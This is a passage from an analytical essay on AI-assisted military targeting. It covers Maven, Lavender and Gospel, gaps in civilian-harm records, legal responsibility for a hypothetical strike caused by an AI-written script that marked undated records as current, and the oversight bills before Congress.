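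The public account leaves out what the commander knew and how long he had to decide. He may have had other reasons to fear the car, such as its direction or speed, and it is not clear whether he knew that software had spotted it. He might have attacked just as quickly if a tired analyst had noticed the car first. But without Maven, perhaps nobody would have noticed it, and in that sense the AI probably changed what happened.

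Maven's part in the Barisha strike became public only seven years later. Anyone who studied the strike before 2026 would have classified it as one that did not use AI.

### Strikes with no record of AI

The US military apparently has the same difficulty. On the night of 2 February 2024, it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

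*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, reports two answers from a Central Command spokesperson about the strike. The first was that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and the second was that the command had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes Moore had described.

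Airwars concludes that the military cannot tell which of its strikes used AI. In the second answer, the spokesperson may have meant only that nobody could work out which strikes Moore had in mind. But a command with good records could have looked up the strikes and said what the software had contributed.

The first answer is also weak evidence, because investigators who never ask about AI won't find signs of it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and none of them examined the technology used to choose the target.

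Missing records can hide a benefit as easily as a fault. Suppose AI helped choose 1,000 strikes and 20 were mistaken, while 40 of another 1,000 chosen without AI were mistaken. AI would have halved the error rate. But a researcher who had no records and sorted the strikes into two equal groups by guesswork would find about 30 mistakes in each, and AI would seem to make no difference. The result would be the same if AI had doubled the error rate. People who believe that AI protects civilians therefore have as much reason as its critics to want the records.

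A simple yes or no on whether AI was used would also be too crude, because a detector might find the truck in one strike, while in another a language model summarises the file or a script moves the nomination up the list. Airwars reports that the NGA, the agency behind much of Project Maven, has created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. An investigator could use such a notice if it stayed with the product into the target folder, but it would not reveal a filter that an operator had written for her own use unless she added her own notice.

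American records of civilian harm have got worse. US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates for Somalia in 2025, according to DeCamp, so there is no official count of the civilians killed in 2026's record number of strikes. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, citing an unreleased Pentagon document, that staff cuts took the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and that the centre scrapped a database of harm records. The centre has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, which might help nine people do more of the work of 40. But if the assistant learns from past assessments, it will have few examples of anyone asking whether AI helped choose the target.

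### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, the evidence comes from people who say they used the systems. The Israeli army's Gospel platform produced possible targets so quickly that officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars. A second system, Lavender, scored people by their apparent links to Hamas and at one stage identified 37,000 as potential targets.

An Israeli intelligence source who checked Lavender's suggestions said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". The source checked dozens of targets a day and felt that a human added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

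In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham first published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. It appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet. The officers said that the army adopted the target lists produced by Lavender, an AI system, after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. They said that staff then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly making sure that the target was a man.

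A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 wrong names out of 37,000, although the army did not strike everyone on the list. Checking only for sex would catch some mistakes, for instance when a woman had started using a militant's old phone, but it would miss every case in which the system had confused one man with another. The 10 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on who counted as a member of Hamas. A broader definition would lower the error rate even if the army struck the same people.

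It is not clear that these officers were lightly trained. They worked in intelligence and presumably knew something about targets, but the published testimony contains little about their training on Lavender or its weaknesses. Specialists, rather than the officers, built the system, and somebody at least tested a sample. A script written by a junior operator might get no test, though it would be unlikely to produce tens of thousands of names.

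The army disputes much of this. In 2024 it denied having an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and described its software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, which analysts had to examine independently. It has also said that human analysts make the final decision and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The claim about final decisions is compatible with the officers' account, since a person who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the final decision. The two sides disagree about whether analysts examined the evidence, and the army has not published anything showing how long they took.

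In Gaza, as in Somalia, several things changed at once, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. The magazine cites a Washington Post investigation that found the army used AI to keep up the pace of strikes after it had run through a list of Hamas targets compiled over years. At the same time, the army reportedly raised the number of civilians it would accept killing in a strike on one high-level Hamas member from one to 15. A commander could have raised that limit without AI, and the change could explain a large share of the deaths.

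The two changes may have reinforced each other. The army might have had to slow down when its prepared targets ran out, but the software gave it more to bomb. Strikes on many of these new targets, though, would have exceeded the old limit on civilian harm. Nobody outside the army can say how much each change contributed.

### The case that AI protects civilians

Supporters of AI targeting can point out that people made terrible mistakes without it. In November 2015 American forces struck a building in Ramadi, Iraq, after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. The object was a child, who died in the strike. A good image detector might have recognised the child in the video. The case appears in the military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties since 2014. The New York Times obtained the assessments and found that they revealed deeply flawed intelligence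 and rushed targeting.

Palantir has built a "collateral concern check" that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The user chooses the radius, the data and the number of checks, but the search always includes the no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add newer material, such as phone locations, social media videos and reports from aid workers. Its engineers also demonstrated AI that detects civilians near a target and lets a targeting officer confirm or reject the detections.

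The search is a good use of a script. It compares every target with sources that an analyst in a hurry might never open, and its mistakes are usually easy to correct, because a false alarm takes some time to check but does not kill anyone. But the results depend on the settings. A search with a radius of 50 metres will miss a school 80 metres away, even if the bomb can damage it. A user under pressure could also reduce the number of checks.

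Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries do better, but she sees a tension between its speed and the time it takes to find out who is near a target. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, welcomes the tools but doubts they would be useful in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day. Yet a commander with that many targets has the least time to check them by hand. Deptula says the important targets there would be bunkers far from civilians. An unnamed Pentagon official was less sure and warned that speed itself puts civilians at much higher risk.

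The advocates offer very little data. The magazine's article contains no count of the strikes such a check has stopped or the civilians it has saved. Bot Mutiny reports that when Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about Somalia, its spokesperson called the technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures.

The best academic support is King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*. Anthony King of the University of Exeter studied how the 18th Airborne Corps helped Ukraine find Russian targets in 2022, many of which Ukrainian artillery and rockets then hit. He concluded that data and AI made it possible to target opponents more accurately. Accuracy against Russian units is a real benefit and could well spare people nearby, but finding more soldiers to hit does not necessarily mean hitting fewer civilians. King's second case, a British Army operation to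 test the people of Liverpool for COVID-19, is even less relevant to civilian casualties.

Supporters and critics also often measure different things. Supporters tend to mean the harm per strike, while monitors such as Airwars mostly count total deaths. If a tool halves the civilian deaths per strike and the military uses the time it saves to carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half, and both sides are right about their own measure. In Somalia, both measures rose, but for reasons that may have had nothing to do with AI.

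The military could run the collateral check on the targets from its own 1,300 assessments, mixed with strikes that harmed no civilians. The check would use only data from before each strike, and the military would count how many of the known mistakes it flagged. The results would cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody reported at the time, but they would give advocates much more evidence than they have now.

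### Counts and anonymous testimony

Death counts are more reliable than critics often suggest, at least for known strikes. American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen over seven weeks in spring 2025. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares Airwars' figures with those in a Pentagon report to Congress. For a strike on the port of Ras Isa, Airwars had found at least 84 civilian deaths, and the Pentagon accepted 80. For a strike on a house in Sanaa, Airwars had found three or four, and the Pentagon accepted five. The two counts were not entirely independent, because Airwars had referred the cases to the military, but the Pentagon had strong reason to prefer lower numbers.

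The gap is much wider for whole campaigns. Airwars counts at least 224 civilians killed in Yemen in at least 30 incidents, while the Pentagon accepted 153 deaths in three incidents. When Airwars published its minimum count of 71 civilian deaths in Somalia, the command had admitted two in more than a decade. Monitors depend on someone reporting a death, so they miss deaths in places with no phone signal or where armed groups control the news. They can also overcount, because an armed group may describe its dead fighters as civilians. If local reporting improves between two periods, recorded deaths can rise even though no more people died.

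A count also doesn't show how the target was chosen. Airwars can document which house a missile hit and who was inside, but it usually can't find out whether a detector, a tired analyst or an old database entry put the house on the target list.

Anonymous officers can describe how they checked targets, which satellite images cannot show. One described spending 20 seconds on each name. Sources often have good reasons to hide their identity, since they could lose their jobs or go to prison for speaking openly. But six officers are a tiny share of those who worked on targets in Gaza. Those who talk to journalists may be the most troubled, and an officer who regrets a strike may prefer to blame the machine. Officers who spent longer on each name would have had a less interesting story and perhaps no reason to contact a reporter.

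Agreement among sources is stronger evidence when they saw the same thing than when they heard the same story. The officers Abraham interviewed had direct experience, so their agreement counts for more, but readers cannot check who worked where. An army spokesperson is easier to identify but has at least as strong a motive to give a misleading account.

Strike records and testimony would be far more useful if they could be linked. An officer's account of a hurried week cannot be matched to the addresses in Airwars' records that the officer approved as targets. Targeting software could make this link almost automatically by saving when a person opened each target's record, what they looked at and when they approved it. If the Israeli army kept such times for Lavender, it could show whether 20-second reviews were typical or one officer's habit.

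## Who is responsible when an AI-written script contributes to a wrongful strike

Suppose an aircraft bombs the covered market in the hypothetical blank-date case and kills thirty people. An AI-written script that nobody had vetted had marked the site "current", and an officer approved the strike in good faith. Separate rules govern the care people must take before an attack, when they are criminally liable, and what their state owes afterwards, so the bombing could break one set and not the others.

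### The duty to check a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed rules on precautions. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. Anyone able to stop an attack must do so if the target turns out to be civilian.

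The officer who approved the strike clearly decided upon it. It is less clear whether the operator planned or decided upon it, because she sorted records before anyone had planned an attack on the market. Switzerland at first accepted the duty to take precautions only for officers commanding a battalion or more, and dropped that condition in 2005. The most sensible reading is probably that planners and approvers may rely on junior staff if they have good reason to think the work is sound.

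The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as treaty law. It did ratify the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which mostly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. It is also a party to the 1907 Hague Regulations, which require attackers to spare hospitals, places of worship and a few other kinds of building as far as possible. Both contain little about markets. However, the US government accepts some rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under these rules, its forces must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. The government disputes how much of the protocol's exact wording has become custom.

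The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in July 2023, also tells decision-makers to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The approver could answer that the market's record indicated a depot, and the dispute would then be about whether she had enough reason to trust the record.

Weapons treaties that the United States has ratified define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military circumstances. Opening the market's original record would have taken a minute and shown the blank date. Getting a new satellite image might have taken hours, but the strike could have waited because the depot had stood in one place for years. The staff therefore probably failed to take feasible precautions. If the target had been a missile launcher preparing to fire, they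 would have had time for much less checking.

The legal researcher Marta Bo argues in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026) that relying on old data can itself breach the duty. She writes that AI targeting platforms let planners choose which data to use and can flag old records, so a failure to set them up properly is preventable. She may overstate what the software does, since Maven reportedly did not flag the Minab record. But her argument applies well to a home-made script, because somebody could have chosen a different rule for missing dates.

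### When a mistake becomes a crime

Careless checking can break the law without being a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, makes it a crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians or civilian objects. Someone who sincerely believes that a market is a depot does not intend to attack civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could also be enough, meaning the attacker knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. Under either approach, a person who merely should have noticed the mistake is not guilty of this crime.

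Bo agrees that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She finds it hard to argue that the people who targeted the Minab school did not at least consciously accept the risk. That goes beyond the public evidence about any individual, because consciously accepting a risk requires being aware of it, and no account shows that the officers who created the coordinates were aware of it. If CNN's report that senior commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence is right, it would be much better evidence of recklessness.

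The US military has taken a narrower view. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. American military law also contains lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty through neglect, of which a court martial can convict someone who knew, or should have known, what the duty was.

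Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by subordinates if he knew or had reason to know of them and did not try to prevent or punish them. It probably doesn't apply to the market strike, because the operator was at most careless and the approver was mistaken, and neither amounts to a war crime. Soldiers often use the term more loosely, to include failures that broke no criminal law but can still cost a commander his post.

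### From the operator to the state

The operator knew what she had asked for but didn't realize that sixty records had no date. She could have found this with a quick test if someone had taught her to run one. She could fix the rule, but she had no power to delay a strike. Even a charge of dereliction would be weak unless her unit had told her to test scripts, and she may not be one of the developers accountable under Instruction 8430.01. Her position would be much worse if she had read a note from the model saying that the script treated missing dates as today's date, and had forwarded the list anyway.

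Suppose a colleague in another office then copies her script and runs it on 1,000 records, 300 of which have no date. He hasn't seen her request or any note from the model. If she described the script as a filter for current sites, she unintentionally misled him. But he chose to use it on data she had never seen, and he could have checked a few of the original records first. He could also have stopped using it in his own office, though other copies might have stayed in use elsewhere.

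The approver may not have known that a script existed, but she could have asked when somebody last looked at the building and what they saw. Lawyers judge such decisions by the information reasonably available at the time. She had the most direct power to save the market, since she could have refused the strike or asked for a recent image. How much blame she deserves depends on how many other targets she had to approve that day and how much time she had.

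The commander largely determined her workload, and he set the pace, the training and the policy on vetting. He had probably never heard of this script, but he had reason to expect scripts like it because the Army encourages soldiers to build their own tools. He had the power to require vetting, test his staff with faulty records or assign a programmer to check scripts.

A commander whose troops are under attack can make a good argument that the pace of the campaign made closer checks infeasible. The argument is much weaker when his own side has prepared the campaign for months and chosen the day it starts. Striking quickly can have military value, for example by destroying missiles before the enemy can launch them, but this doesn't justify rushing the attack on an old depot. The commander probably deserves the largest share of the blame for the strike on the market, although he is also unlikely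 to face a criminal charge.

The software company knew nothing about these records. It could have known from its own tests that its model sometimes guesses at missing values, and it could have changed the tool to send records with blank dates to a person. After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. That defence is reasonable when a customer's record is wrong, but not when the company's own tool writes a bad rule. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) points out that the military has limited ability to inspect proprietary software. In 2025 the Army called a communications system by Palantir and Anduril a "black box" because it could not tell whether unauthorised users had access, a problem it has apparently since reduced.

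Victims would find it hard to sue the company. Since 1988 the US Supreme Court has protected contractors that build military equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and warn of the dangers they know about. The developer of a general-purpose language model may not qualify, since the government did not specify the model's design, but some courts have also rejected claims that arise from combat.

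A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state must make reparation when conduct attributable to it breaches its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even when they exceed their orders. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether an honest and reasonable mistake counts as a breach. The United States would struggle to call the market strike reasonable, because the blank date was in its own files. Similarly, the officers who targeted the Minab school may not have known about the 2019 note, but the American government had it.

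Enforcement is weak because few courts could order the United States to pay, though it sometimes pays anyway. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and later $28 million for the damage to the building. It described the payment for the victims as voluntary and did not admit legal liability.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that with certain machines, nobody can fairly be held responsible, whatever the law says. Andreas Matthias made the argument about learning machines in general in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a version to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, it runs as follows:

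1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can always predict its behaviour.
3. They are therefore not responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

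Sparrow adds that a just war requires that somebody can justly be held responsible for each death. He concludes that armies should not use a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.

The claim about prediction does not fit the blank-date script, which follows a fixed rule. Anyone who runs one undated record through it can predict how it will treat the other fifty-nine. The language model was less predictable when it wrote the script, but the operator had the finished code and could have tested it before anyone used the list. The argument is more persuasive for a function that calls a language model on every record, or for an agent that writes and discards scripts without showing them to anyone.

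The usual reply is that commanders remain answerable. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army information operations officer, writes in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that machines "do not inherit command responsibility". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) also finds that existing law clearly places responsibility on people, whether or not they use AI. Matthias and Sparrow could accept this as a description of the law and still ask whether it is fair to blame a commander for something he could not predict.

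A better reply denies that responsibility requires so much prediction. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but is responsible for letting it run loose. Similarly, a commander can be at fault for relying on an untested tool, even if he could not have predicted its particular mistake. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame commanders for what an autonomous weapon does outside their control, but it is fair to blame them for carelessly deciding to use it. If a tool fails despite proper testing, perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a well-made bomb goes off course, but the state can still compensate the victims.

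In practice, it may be harder to prove who was responsible. The operator, the colleague, the approver and the commander each made a fairly small mistake, and each can blame the others. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that "black-box decisions" can obscure human accountability. Bo expects investigations to face the same problem, as well as secrecy. Better records could solve much of this problem, but they would not answer Matthias's argument.

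### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which blame falls on somebody who had little control. In a 2019 article she called that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her comparison a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

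One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for which the operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their control panel showed only whether the valve had received a signal to open. When the light went out, they believed the valve had closed. The word "current" in the blank-date list was misleading in much the same way, because it was the result of a rule but seemed to describe the building.

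The operator who made the script would be easy to blame because her name is on the file, her mistake takes one sentence to explain, and a commander can announce that he has retrained her. The decision to make vetting optional involved more senior people and is harder to describe as a mistake. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other employees. But those punished after Kunduz included a general. In the Minab case, the Pentagon has not publicly blamed any individual.

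Junior staff can still deserve some blame. An operator who ignores a clear warning has done wrong, however bad her training was. But punishing every honest mistake would lead other staff to hide their scripts, and then nobody could test them.

### Whether a person's approval is enough

Pentagon officials usually answer concerns about AI by saying that people make the final decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, according to CNN. CNN also reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

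On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, one each from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or the companies that make the software, so the case for present practice has to come from other sources.

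Several officers have made that case. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Votel recalls that Central Command collected far more information than its analysts could process and left much of it "on the floor". Some of that unread information may have shown where civilians were. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites a general who said AI cut the time needed to send threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. She also thinks analysts must know when to question the AI.

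David Deptula, the retired general who welcomed Palantir's civilian-harm tools, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The blank-date script only supports it, since it can't order a strike. But the approver sees only the records the script keeps, and the script removed the only sign that something was wrong with the market. Deptula might agree that this is a problem, because his standard is whether people retain appropriate judgement over the use of force.

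Fecteau gives the fullest defence. He describes a process in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target and a commander decides, but he concedes that reviewers may "increasingly validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". He cites Minab to show that people are still involved, writing that they validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. If he is right, those people approved an attack on a school with a painted playground. He also describes the error as missing how close the school was to a military compound, but the UN mission found that the school was the intended point of impact.

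Critics can also overstate how hard it is to check an AI's conclusion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that a person could not sift through the thousands of data points behind a conclusion to find out whether it was wrong. That is true of retracing the model's work, but a reviewer can sometimes check the conclusion in other ways, such as looking at a recent picture of a building. Checking a person whom software has linked to an armed group is much harder, because no single picture can show whether the link is real.

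An approver can also fail to notice that her evidence is no longer independent. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the UN, describes militaries using AI to choose targets and to weigh expected civilian harm. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has also used AI to evaluate whether strikes are legal. If one system proposes the target, estimates the harm and assesses whether the strike is legal, all three results may depend on the same wrong record.

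A human approval is worth little unless the approver has time to look at evidence that did not come from the same software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. The average does not show how long anyone spent on each decision, since many officers could have shared the work and approved some targets weeks earlier.

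### What each remedy would catch

The proposed remedies address different faults. The table compares how they apply to the blank-date script, the Minab record and an approver who has 45 seconds per target.

| Remedy | Blank-date script | Minab record | Rushed approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified operators | Likely to catch it, if the course covers missing data | Unlikely, because the database was already wrong | No help |
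| Independent tests of scripts | Would catch it, if a test record has no date | No help | No help |
| Separate data for the second check | Likely to catch it with a recent image | Likely to catch it with a recent image or the school's website | Helps only with more time |
| Logs | Show afterwards which lists the script affected | Show afterwards who saw which record | Show how long each review took |
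| Limits on pace | Help only if someone opens the original record | Help only if someone looks at the building | Would deal with the cause |
| Reporting to Congress | Little direct help | Could reveal staff cuts and old databases | Could reveal the pace |

Checking against separate data works best because it can catch both a bad script and a bad record. It need not be slow for targets that staff prepare in advance. If 25 reviewers split 1,000 targets and spent 15 minutes on each, they would finish in ten hours. It works less well when a target appears suddenly or no recent image exists.

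Certification would help most if it tested people on faulty scripts. Most of the Senate bills that Just Security compares require training in what systems can and cannot do, but they do not describe what good training involves or how it should deal with overreliance. A separate bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of its staff. The study might show whether operators still know how to check a record two years after certification.

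Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. The blank-date script would almost certainly fail such a test, but the standard does not apply to office software. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present.

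Any such requirement needs people to carry it out. The Senate committee's bill would give more work to the Pentagon's main office for operational testing. But the Pentagon has halved that office's staff, according to the Brennan Center, and this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

Logs could prevent a second strike, though they would not have prevented the one on the market. Once investigators had found the faulty rule, they could trace every list it had affected, including the colleague's. Bo mentions audit trails based on blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, but an ordinary log that operators cannot edit would probably be enough. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends that operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions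 in a form that outsiders can review. These records would also protect junior staff by showing who had decided to skip vetting.

Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills deals with the pace or scale of AI-enabled operations. A fixed limit on targets per day would be crude, since some wars involve more lawful targets than others and troops under attack need help at once. A minimum review time for targets prepared in advance would be easier to justify. It would slow commanders somewhat, and the extra time might not help an approver who is looking at a misleading screen.

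Congress can ask about pace even if no limit is set on it. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Reports to Congress are too slow and general to catch a faulty script, but they can reach the people who decide on staffing and vetting. The bills require the wrong kinds of reports for this purpose. Just Security notes that most focus on technical failures and operational incidents, while few require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on AI. The blank-date script never failed technically, so an incident report might not have mentioned it.

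### The bills in Congress

Congress is considering most of these ideas as part of the annual defence bill. One reason to put them into law, according to the advocacy group ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. The directive does not define its standard of human judgement.

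The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defense bill in June 2026. According to Just Security, Section 1647 would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force. The section covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Staff would learn to question and override AI output, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, which, according to Arms Control Today, would include near misses. Another section would require a clear and accountable human chain of command for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Sen. Kelly had a provision on human authority over lethal force added to the bill.

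The House committee's version is less detailed but broader in one respect. Section 1524 would extend the Pentagon's directive to AI-enabled systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, with requirements for traceability, testing and training. Another section would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Three House members from both parties introduced a separate bill in July to keep the final decision on lethal force with people, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

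None of this was law by 8 December 2026, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That text provides for a joint explanatory statement, as compromise versions of the defence bill normally do. The committees' targeting provisions will take effect only if they remain in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

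Even the House committee's broad wording might not cover the blank-date script. A model wrote the script, but the script contains no AI, so a lawyer could argue that it is not an "AI-enabled system". It might count if it ran inside Maven, but probably not if it ran on the operator's own computer. Congress could avoid the problem by covering any software that selects or ranks possible targets, whether a person or a model wrote it.
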